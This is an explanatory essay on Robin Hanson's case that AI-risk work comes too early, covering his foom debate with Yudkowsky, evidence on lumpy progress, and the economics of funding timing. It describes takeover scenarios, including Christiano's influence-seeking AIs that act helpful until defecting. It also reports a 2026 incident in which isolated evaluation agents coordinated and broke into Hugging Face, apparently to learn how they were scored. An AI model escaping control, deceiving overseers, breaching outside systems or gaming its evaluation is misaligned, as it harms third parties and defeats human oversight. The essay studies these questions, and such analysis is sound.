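# Robin Hanson's argument that it is too early to work on AI risk

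## What Hanson claims and where the claim came from

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Since 2008 he has argued that most efforts to prevent disasters from advanced artificial intelligence come too early, and that the same money and talent would do more good later, once such systems exist and people understand how they work. According to a biography in the magazine Reason, he did AI research from 1984 to 1993.

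In this debate, AI risk means the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and does very large or permanent harm. An example would be an AI that ran an army and stopped obeying its government. Much of the work on AI risk aims at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A taxi company's scheduling program would be misaligned if it cancelled difficult trips to improve its punctuality score instead of sending cars to waiting passengers. People worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do. A system that could replace both a company's accountants and its engineers would be close to AGI.

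Most of Hanson's disagreement with alignment researchers involves two more terms, lumpiness and foom. Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. A drug that cures a disease outright is a lump, while the fuel economy of cars has improved through small gains. Foom is an extreme case of lumpiness, a local intelligence explosion in which one initially small AI project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months.

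In August 2017 Hanson described how a foom would have to happen. A small team finds one big innovation in AI design. The improved system helps the team find several more, each of which improves it further, while everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. Alternatively, the system crosses some threshold past which its ability grows much faster than its size. Soon the system is better than the rest of the world combined at a key task, either taking resources from others or improving its own abilities, and it uses that lead to take over. A person can expect machines to outthink humans soon, and a machine economy to grow much faster than today's, without expecting a foom, which also requires one project, tiny at the start, to overtake all the others combined.

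### The 2008 debate

In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both wrote for Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. That November and December, they argued in a long series of posts over whether foom was likely. The institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools for making tools would improve one another so fast that the company could come to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team worked for years on tools for building better tools and showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. The team displaced no one and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

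On 18 November he wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would be a development of "almost unprecedented impact and risk, well worth considering now". They also agreed that some people should be thinking about how to make it "friendly", Yudkowsky's word for AI with goals that are good for humanity. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

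By 7 December Hanson had decided that the main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. He separated a system's architecture (its few most important design features) from its content (the many small modular pieces inside it). If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, and developers share content and standards, then the whole industry may grow very quickly without any single project leaving the rest behind. Hanson guessed that a takeover would require roughly sixty doublings of a system's effectiveness, which he understood Yudkowsky to expect within about a week. Twenty deep insights that each doubled effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough.

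Yudkowsky rejected that reading. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, that the AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machinery, and that it would grow further after that. A two-year foom would support his argument as well as a one-week foom. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". So both men cared less about the speed of the foom than about whether outsiders would notice it in time.

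Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about a danger that doesn't depend on there being a single winner. Yudkowsky feared that AIs in general would find it easy to agree among themselves to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson thought AIs would need those same institutions to keep peace with one another and would hesitate to damage them. Hanson's later posts treat foom as the main reason for early concern, but even in 2008 it was not Yudkowsky's only reason.

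The advice to wait came near the end, in a comment thread. Yudkowsky had asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans, since somebody should do so even if the chances were small. He objected only that people who overestimated those chances would neglect other important scenarios. When pressed for an answer, he asked whether there was some way "to delay thinking on your problem until after it appears". They debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's reference page on the dispute, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

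### From a comment to a position

Hanson developed the case for waiting in five later statements.

- **August 2017.** He argued that foom remained the main reason for society at large to worry about AI risk now, and that without it law, competition, social norms and politics should restrain AI systems much as they restrain organizations.
- **Autumn 2017.** In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017) he worked through a future without foom, in which software does almost every job, and concluded that failures of control there would mostly hurt the people who relied on the failed system.
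- **September 2019.** In an interview with a research group that studies the future of AI, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put numbers on how many researchers would be enough and warned that alarms raised too early would make later ones harder to believe.
- **June 2022.** In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) he turned to researchers who reject foom and still call AI risk urgent, and asked why early work on control should be especially valuable if AI is no lumpier than other technologies.
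- **March 2023.** With ChatGPT alarming many people, he extended the argument from research to regulation and opposed slowing AI until researchers had learned to control it, because he feared that rules born of fear would stop progress altogether.

The 2023 step is a separate claim. Someone could agree that alignment research is premature and still want AI to advance more slowly, to give the research time to catch up. Hanson's reply depends on his view of regulation, not on his view of when research is useful. He thinks regulation has kept nuclear power from most of its potential.

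### The four premises

Put together, these statements make one argument:

1. Controlling a technology depends on details that nobody knows yet.
2. Resources saved now grow, and people can move them to the problem in time.
3. AI advances gradually and in many hands, so problems show while they are small.
4. The point at which they show is still far off.

Therefore only a small group should work on the problem now.

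Hanson supports the first premise with the example of how engineers make a nuclear plant safe. They go through the design and ask what happens if this pipe bursts, if that strut breaks, or if both fail together. He told AI Impacts that this exercise needs a particular plan and that nobody can do it with a sparse, abstract description. He therefore compares early alignment work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war.

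The second premise is partly financial, since money invested today buys more analysis later. It also includes the claim that people can turn savings into trained researchers and working methods before the danger arrives, and compound interest is no evidence for that.

Car crashes illustrate the third. Each one is small and local, so society could wait for crashes to happen before working out how to prevent them. Hanson expects most AI failures to be like this because he expects many competing suppliers with similar abilities, and he cites the history of innovation, in which most gains have been small. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* applies the same reasoning to AIs that deliberately escape control. Hanson treats an AI manager that stops obeying a firm's investors as a coup, which firms and armies already have ways of dealing with, and he argues that one firm's loss of control doesn't much threaten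 other firms.

The fourth premise sets how long to wait, and in 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. His interviewer, Bergal (2019), suspected that this long timeline explained much of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk. The interview supports this. When Bergal described researchers who were developing safety methods for systems like those of the day, Hanson said he had no objection if one assumed that such techniques would lead to broad human-level AI within 20 years. He doubted that they would, and his advice to wait depended on that doubt.

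### Two exceptions

In the August 2017 post, Hanson accepted two reasons for society to care about AI risk early, one of which is a real chance of foom soon.

Hanson explained why with some arithmetic in the 2019 interview. His example assumes that the average forecast for AGI is two centuries away. If AGI will arrive all at once, with no visible stages before it, the chance is roughly 1 in 200 every year, including next year, and Hanson accepted that half a percent is high enough to do something about. If AGI instead requires many small steps, most of which are clearly still ahead, the chance for next year is far lower.

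Foom would also make it impossible to correct mistakes afterwards. Courts, competitors and governments can discipline a rogue firm because together they are stronger than it is, but they would not be stronger than a system that had outgrown the rest of the world. Safety would then depend on someone having got the system's initial design right. Money saved for later safety work would be useless if it were still unspent when foom happened. The first premise would still hold, though, because foom would make early work necessary but no easier to do without knowing the details.

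The other exception is for people who want today's humans to keep tight control over all future generations, even once those successors, biological or artificial, are far more capable. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to its successors, despite wills and contracts. Anyone who wants to escape that pattern has a reason to begin before the successors take over. Hanson called the problem very hard "and not obviously worth solving". In 2022 he added that people who fear drifting values should try to slow social change in general, since big changes can happen without AI.

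### What he does not claim

Hanson still thinks AI could be dangerous. He told AI Impacts that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will at some point deserve a fair bit of effort. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he expected a faster economy to bring more frequent wars and revolutions, with more danger for humans who have no sped-up allies to protect them.

Hanson does think AGI is possible. In 2008 he agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence, including brain emulations (computer copies of particular human brains), would more likely than not appear within a century. His book *The Age of Em* describes a society of these emulations. In 2023 he still named AI as the most likely cause of a future transition to an economy that doubles every few months.

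Hanson does think some people should study AI risk now. He said in 2019 that the right number is "not zero at any time", because somebody has to know enough to judge whether the time for a larger effort has come. He thought a dozen might be fine, and he could justify 100 if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory, the study of rational choice. He has sought money for such work himself. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* sets out a request to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to fund his project "AI As Software", which would take 3.75 months of his time.

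Those figures cover abstract thinking about what might go wrong with systems that don't exist yet. Hanson put no such limit on people who fix faults in existing software, and in 2019 he named hackers and deepfakes as problems well worth working on. As real AI systems display more faults, more work falls outside his limit.

Hanson worried less about the number of researchers than about the other people who think seriously about the future, who by his estimate number in the tens or hundreds of thousands. He thought far too many of them were focused on this one scenario. He proposed spreading attention across scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. He didn't specify how much extra, which matters because even a chance below 1% could deserve more than a dozen people if human survival is at stake. Hanson answered that nobody knows how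 extreme a scenario is until someone has explored it, so any such adjustment should be tentative.

In autumn 2017, Hanson proposed two other uses for the money. The first was to save it, so that a larger sum would be available when people understand more. The second was to improve the general institutions people use to control large organizations, which would help with future problems whether or not they involve AI. His example was futarchy, a form of government he had proposed in which voters choose the goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them.

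## Whether AI will advance gradually and in many hands

Waiting is safe only if AI's problems appear while they are still small enough to fix. Hanson expects they will, because he thinks AI will improve in small steps that let people see trouble coming. He also thinks many competing groups will own systems of similar ability, so the damage from one group's failure will stay local. Either prediction could be true without the other. An industry might advance in sudden jumps that every company copies within weeks, or one company might pull steadily and visibly ahead of everyone else.

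### How lumpiness determines the warning

If AGI is 200 years away on average and could arrive in a single step, Hanson's 0.5% chance per year adds up to about 5% over ten years. If AGI instead needs four successive breakthroughs, each taking 50 years on average, the average wait is still 200 years, but the chance of getting all four within ten years falls to about 1 in 18,000. People would also see the first three breakthroughs before AGI arrived.

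Hanson told AI Impacts that even if progress comes in small steps, someone with no idea how much work remains could still be surprised by the last one. To estimate how much remains, he trusted people with long experience of AI research, who, he said, agreed almost uniformly in 2019 that AGI was not close. The example also assumes that the average is 200 years. If it were ten, smooth progress would still give warning, but only a few years of it.

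### The record of past innovation

Hanson's evidence for small steps comes mainly from other technologies. He points out that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotive in service have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. He accepts that there are exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. But he argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that jumps in narrow fields tend to average out over wider ones, and that "mental tasks" is a wider category than energy or transport.

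In March 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research advances in unusually large steps. He quoted a review in *Science* reporting that citations follow the same curve in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson reasoned that if AI advanced in larger steps than other fields, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of citations. He expected recent machine learning to look like other fields, though he hadn't run the comparison.

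Citations measure attention, and Néda, Varga and Biró (2017) found in *Science and Facebook* that shares of Facebook posts fall on the same curve as scientific citations. They concluded that both grow by a similar mechanism, in which popular items attract more attention because they are already popular. If so, the curve is little evidence of how large the cited discoveries are.

*Universality of citation distributions* gives Hanson some support here. Its model separates how knowledge of a paper spreads from the paper's "fitness", a quality mostly fixed at publication. Fitness had nearly the same distribution in physics, economics and mathematics. But fitness is inferred from citations, and none of the three fields is computer science.

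Hanson also acknowledged that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same curve even if the top advance were far bigger in one of them. He thought this unlikely and suggested patent values as a more direct measure. A field whose papers each report a small advance could also still make a sudden gain in ability. A reader of his post pointed to the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

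### AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued largely from self-improvement, but he also pointed to human evolution. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by what seemed to him a modest change in architecture, and humans took over the planet. Hanson answered that the change let humans accumulate culture, a gain that could happen only once. By 2019 he was describing it as a threshold that humans crossed through small improvements in abilities such as imitation and speech. On this account no big redesign was needed, but the consequence was still big, which is what worries Yudkowsky. Hanson also replies that other species couldn't copy human innovations, whereas people and firms can copy one another's.

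In October 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It passed human level after three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He noted that the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and that DeepMind didn't need a market full of specialized components to build it. Go programs had also gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, with no self-improvement. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo isn't a general AI.

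Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and expected broad abilities to need complicated combinations of them. In the March 2018 post, he compared AlphaGo Zero to one big earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. Yudkowsky had asked in a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Besides the citation test, Hanson's answer was two unusually large advances in a row.

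The earthquake comparison works best where there is a long past record, as there is in seismology. Modern machine learning was only a few years old in 2017, so a single large step should have changed estimates more than Hanson allowed. He also told AI Impacts that AlphaGo looked ahead of trend by date but on trend by the computing power used. That helps explain the result but doesn't make it less sudden, because a company can decide at any time to use far more computing power on a problem.

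### A direct measurement of one lump

Hanson said in 2019 that the most persuasive evidence against his view would be an innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. He suggested varying a system's architecture and measuring the difference. A 10% improvement would hardly affect when AGI arrives, but whoever found an architecture that was better by a factor of 10 or 100 could get far ahead of others.

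Researchers have since made this kind of measurement for the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. They estimate how much more computing power an older design would need to match it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 103 transformers with 127 other models and found that an older design would need about seven times as much. On a logarithmic scale, that gain was about 20% of nine years' progress in algorithms, or nearly two years' worth.

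Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues got a much larger figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading older design, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the computing power used. Extending this trend to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a factor of 352, compared with 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data and 2.6 from all the smaller changes they counted together. The switch therefore accounts for 72% of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale, and they describe the history as "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. But their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by commercial standards, so the factor of 352 depends on the trend continuing far beyond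 what they tested.

If the figure is even roughly right, the transformer was a lump by Hanson's own standard, but the episode was still fairly decentralized. Google didn't overtake everyone. It published the design, and rivals adopted it. Much of the benefit came later, as the whole industry bought more computing power (at 2017 budgets, the factor was about 77).

Two other findings fit Hanson's argument less well. A design whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small trials, so outsiders may not recognize its advantage until someone has spent heavily on it. And Gundlach and colleagues infer that the developers with the biggest budgets gained the most from better algorithms.

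The transformer may not be the only recent lump. The same paper cites an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave as much benefit as a tenfold increase in training computation. Hanson never said how large a step must be to count as a lump, so we can't tell whether AI has now had two in a row. We also have no comparable breakdown for locomotives or medicines to show whether AI is lumpier than other technologies. But the assumption that it isn't needs more defense than it did in 2018.

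### Firms and armies as a model for AI

Hanson argues that even big steps would do limited damage if many groups took them at the same time. He observes that people mostly harm one another through roles such as employer, landlord or soldier, and that competition limits the harm. An employee can leave a bad employer, and an army faces other armies. AIs that take over these roles will face rival AIs, and humans will have AI advisers. He also notes that firms and governments are already far more capable than any one person, and people don't seem much worse off for it.

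Hanson doesn't expect one AI to absorb all the others. His 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares the fear that one will to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Most firms stay smaller because they can buy many things more cheaply than they can make them, and Hanson expected AI to divide up similarly, into many services with narrow tasks. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whom he quotes, expected a single system trained on a whole job to beat one assembled from parts. So far the market fits Shah's view better, since the leading companies sell general models that write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. That weakens Hanson's expectation of narrow tasks, although several companies compete to sell such models.

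According to *An Outside View of AI Control*, the risky tasks are the broad ones, such as management, investment, law and government. If control fails in these tasks, investors might lose their money, or citizens who let an AI direct their police might suffer wrongful arrests. Hanson expects AIs to keep using law and property rights to control one another, and he expects that the same rules can protect humans. He would rely on liability insurance for cars and aircraft, which can hurt bystanders.

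No insurer can pay for a loss larger than its assets. Hanson makes an exception for weapons, which do more harm the better they work, and he grants that "local" losses grow as more of the world becomes connected. The comparison with firms is therefore stronger for ordinary business failures than for the very large harms that concern alignment researchers.

### Losing control without a foom

Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) answered Hanson's claim that foom was still the main reason to worry now. Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, gave four others:

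- Property rights may not hold once AIs are far more capable than the humans who own things.
- Giving an AI the right values probably makes it costlier to design and run, so if unaligned systems are deployed first, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs' share of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by ours, leaving little time to solve alignment.
- Superintelligent AIs may soon follow human-level ones and find ways to change what people believe and value, which secure property does nothing to prevent.

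The point about cost is awkward for Hanson because it makes competition part of the problem. A company usually loses customers if its product disobeys them, but when the defect is invisible, competition puts the company that spent money avoiding it at a disadvantage. One commenter objected that developers will build in control anyway because nobody wants an uncontrollable AI, though he or she thought full alignment of values was probably much harder. Hanson replied mainly that without a foom there would be warning, and that people could put far more resources into the problem then.

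Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, doubted that there would be a clear warning. *What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) describes two ways to lose control while AI spreads gradually through the economy. In one, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces improve the crime figures by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while, people notice these problems and fix the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to follow. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

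In the other scenario, training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence, and it would behave helpfully for as long as that was useful to it. Then a war or a serious cyberattack might set off many automated failures at once, when humans could no longer recover. Christiano added that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before the catastrophe. Car crashes, by contrast, come in every size, so people learn a lot by waiting for them to happen.

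Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) treated this as a problem economists know well. A principal hires an agent, can't see everything the agent knows or does, and so gets less than full value while the agent keeps some extra gain. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses stay modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing advisers. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter advisers. He wrote that even if AI did turn out to be an unusually bad agent, that wouldn't justify working on the problem before anyone knew the details.

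Christiano responded that these models make the principal perfectly rational too. The young ruler can also lose when a neighboring king gets smarter advisers, because keeping up means deferring more and more to advisers the child can't follow. Christiano worried that humanity's share of influence over the future could shrink even while humans got richer. Hanson told AI Impacts that this baffled him because he had thought agency failure was the whole point. He also said that any large social change can redistribute wealth.

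Economists have rarely modeled a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and most of their models assume that courts can enforce contracts. We therefore can't learn much from their results about Christiano's case. Hanson's own list of what makes agents harder to manage, which includes hidden actions and easy coordination among agents, may be more useful.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Recent events support Hanson's view on decentralization. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals about four months of progress. Eight days after Claude Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied it. Open-weight models, which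 anyone can download and run, trail by months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). These comparisons cover only released models, so a company's lead with an unreleased model could go unnoticed for a while.

Such a lead would matter most if AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the companies' reports conflict on whether it has. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind said in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said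 AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. An agent can complete half of a lab's short tasks without doubling the lab's speed, if the slow work is in other tasks. The reports do show that some form of the self-improvement Yudkowsky described in 2008 has started, but in several companies at about the same time. A foom would require one company to benefit far more than the rest, and the November scores show no sign of that yet.

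Hanson's claim that failures mainly hurt the owner has held up less well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mostly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

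The break-in was visible and the world recovered from it, as Hanson would expect of an early failure. But the victim hadn't deployed the agents, and hundreds of them worked together, whereas Hanson's argument relies on AIs checking one another. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Liability is one of the restraints Hanson counts on, and it can work here because the damage was limited and OpenAI still exists to be held liable.

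## Whether work done later is worth more

Even if there is warning before AI becomes dangerous, waiting is better only if the money and people held back do more good once the warning comes. Hanson expects they will, because people will know more by then and savings will have grown. Some who dispute this agree with him that a lot of early research will address the wrong problems.

### The year 1000

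In 2019 AI Impacts asked Hanson about field-building, which means recruiting and training people now for a problem that may come later. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of handling nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said a field is worth building just before people need it, and that building one ten or a thousand times too early is "crazy". A thinker in the year 1000 might have guessed correctly that two countries can both gain by agreeing not to build some weapon, but could have done nothing useful with the idea.

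*An Outside View of AI Control* makes a similar comparison with institutions. People 100,000 years ago could have tried to work out how to control rulers, and people a thousand years ago could have done the same for complex firms. Hanson thinks they would have achieved little, and that it wasn't too late to start once rulers and firms existed.

People in the year 1000 had no early version of a nuclear weapon to study, whereas AI researchers in the late 2010s had early versions of today's systems. The researchers had neural networks that learned from rewards and, from 2017, the transformer, which language models still use. Physicists in 1939 are a closer comparison. They couldn't have analyzed the faults of a missile, but they knew that uranium atoms could split and release energy, and they could measure this.

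The comparison was fairer in 2008, before large neural networks had shown much promise. Even in 2019 people could only guess which techniques would last, and Hanson doubted that the existing ones would lead to AGI within 20 years. The comparison therefore depends largely on his timeline. If a field takes fifteen years to build, starting in 2015 was far too early for AGI in 2150 but about right for AGI in the 2030s.

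### Two early bets

Hanson also argued that engineers need a particular design before they can list the ways it might fail. If he is right, early alignment research should have succeeded mainly where researchers had real systems to work on. Two research programs that began before ChatGPT fit that prediction fairly well.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way for AI systems to learn from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward that trains the system. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a hand-written scoring rule. Over the next five years OpenAI applied the method to language models, first to adjust their style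 and summarize text, then to make them follow instructions. In 2022 it used the method to train ChatGPT.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, worked on the mathematics of ideal agents, because its researchers doubted that anyone could make an advanced AI safe without a better theory of how such agents reason. They proved new theorems, and Hanson granted in 2019 that people worried about AI risk had pushed decision theory in directions that others had ignored. But the work did not produce a method that AI companies could use to control their systems. In January 2024 the institute said that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the institute would prioritize policy and public communication. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of the people and organizations in the field, lists the institute's technical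 work as ending in 2024.

These results support Hanson's view that useful safety work needs concrete systems, but they don't support waiting, because simple versions of those systems already existed in 2017. These are also only two cases, and both can be read differently. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have needed something like preference learning, so someone might have invented it by 2022 anyway. Preference learning also rewards answers that people like, so it is a weak safeguard when they can't tell whether an answer is right. The institute thought the problem was hard and the remaining time short, which would have been a reason to begin sooner. It didn't conclude that it had begun too soon.

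### What a saved dollar buys

The philosopher Toby Ord expected AI much sooner than Hanson did, but he came close to Hanson's view on direct research in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord wrote that people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that she chose the wrong danger or approach, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that newer tools make it easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

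A discount like this multiplies the return from investing. For example, suppose a donor can spend $1 million on alignment now or invest it for 18 years at 5% a year, where it would grow to about $2.4 million. If better knowledge makes each later dollar three times as useful, waiting multiplies the value of the gift by about 7.2. But the field may grow in the meantime, and other donors may pay for the best projects. If the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the field's yearly spending, giving now does more good only if that spending grows more than 7.2-fold over the 18 years.

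Hanson would say that three is far too low. In autumn 2017 he wrote that people could not learn much about controlling advanced software because they knew too little about how it would be arranged and used. If a later dollar is ten times as useful as an early one, the field has to grow 24-fold before giving early is better, and if it is a hundred times as useful, about 240-fold. If early work is worth nothing, giving early is never better, however much the field grows.

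The field's history allows a rough check. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025. It originally put the 2015 figure at about 50, but its author agreed this was too high when a reader recalled at most 30 people doing research on large-scale AI risk that year. If spending grew in line with headcount, it rose at least 20-fold in ten years, while money saved at 5% grew by a factor of 1.6. Waiting from 2015 to 2025 was therefore better only if new knowledge made each dollar more than about 12 times as useful. Ord guessed more than ten times, so the choice is close on these numbers.

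### Whether money can replace time

The calculation assumes that the more people work on a problem in the same year, the less each of them accomplishes. Hanson rejected that idea in the comments under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Wei Dai's 2019 post giving reasons other than foom for starting early. "Solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted," he wrote. He accepted that some problems take a minimum amount of time whatever the resources, but didn't think this was one of them. If he is right, a dollar spent in 2015 and a dollar spent in 2025 add to the same total. Waiting is then better by 7.2 to 1 in the example, however large the field becomes.

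Several commenters doubted this. One guessed that the output of a software project equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, one more person adds about a tenth as much to a team of 100 as to a team of ten, which matches the calculation's assumption. Another said that some sciences had received a thousand times the resources without moving a thousand times faster. This may be because the easy discoveries have already been made, because very few researchers are talented enough to matter, or because large groups struggle to find one another's best work. A third compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have developed the theory fifty times as fast. More specialized problems also take more years of study before anyone can start on them.

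One reply helped Hanson's case. If the solution needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public-key encryption, many teams can try separately, and each adds its own chance of success.

Dai argued that Hanson's advice works worse for talent than for money, because a researcher who stays out of alignment today doesn't create another researcher for later. Even a funder who saves would add to a pool of money that will be large anyway once the warning signs are clear, and would still struggle to turn that money into qualified people. Hanson replied that there is nothing to debate unless somebody can move something, whether it is called "resources" or "talent".

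Dai was right about the money. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $409 million in 2025 and planned to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks of all kinds in 2026. A donor who had invested $1 million at 5% a year in 2019 would have about $1.4 million to add to that. Giving may grow much more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to the technology news site TNW. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion in new giving, spread across all the causes they support.

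Talent may be easier to save than Dai suggested. Someone who spent the 2010s on ordinary machine learning could move to alignment later with most of the necessary skills. Similarly, Ord recommended investing early in education because general skills stay useful even when people turn out to be wrong about which problem matters.

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a simple model of work that more money can't speed up. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them split into five-year pieces that many people can do at once, and the other 100 split into four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer guarantees failure, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years. Soares thinks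 that studying how existing AIs behave divides well among many people, but finding the right concepts for a theory of minds doesn't. That work may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who learned the old theory young enough to replace it.

In that model, Hanson's plan works only if people get at least 25 years of warning. However, Soares made up the numbers and said his real picture was more complicated. Of the factors Ord considered, he was least certain about long sequences of work, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. Readers of Soares's post objected that engineers can work in parallel far more than theorists can, citing the speed of wartime technology. They also objected that people who reason without feedback from reality are often badly wrong. Someone replied that alignment was nowhere near being a well-defined engineering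 problem, and that huge numbers of engineers could help once it was. Another reader asked whether building AGI might also require a long sequence of steps, which would give alignment researchers more time than the model suggests.

AI may also do some of the later work. A company can copy a trained AI much faster than a university can train a specialist, so people who wait may find labor more plentiful than Dai expected. But adding copies doesn't let a research step start before the steps it depends on are finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how a hard limit of this kind could prevent explosive growth even after AI takes over research. It also notes that AI systems might improve their judgment about what to research much faster than humans can, which would shorten the sequence of steps.

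### Preparing for an early arrival

A donor who waits 18 years is betting that AGI won't arrive in the meantime. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how researchers should divide their effort when nobody knows when AI will arrive. He compared two cases, one where human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one where it takes 20 to 70. Like Hanson, he treated total resources as what matters. He assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of all the work done before AI arrives, so an extra unit of work is worth less when the total will be large. Extra work is therefore worth more if AI comes soon, when only people already at work could help, than if it comes late and many others have time to contribute.

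To find the relative value of work on the early case, he multiplied three ratios:

- **Likelihood.** How probable the early case is compared with the late one.
- **Usefulness.** How well today's work fits the early case compared with the late one.
- **Crowding.** How much more work the late case will receive in total.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely. This reply is harder for Hanson to dismiss than Soares's, because it doesn't depend on any of the work taking a long time.

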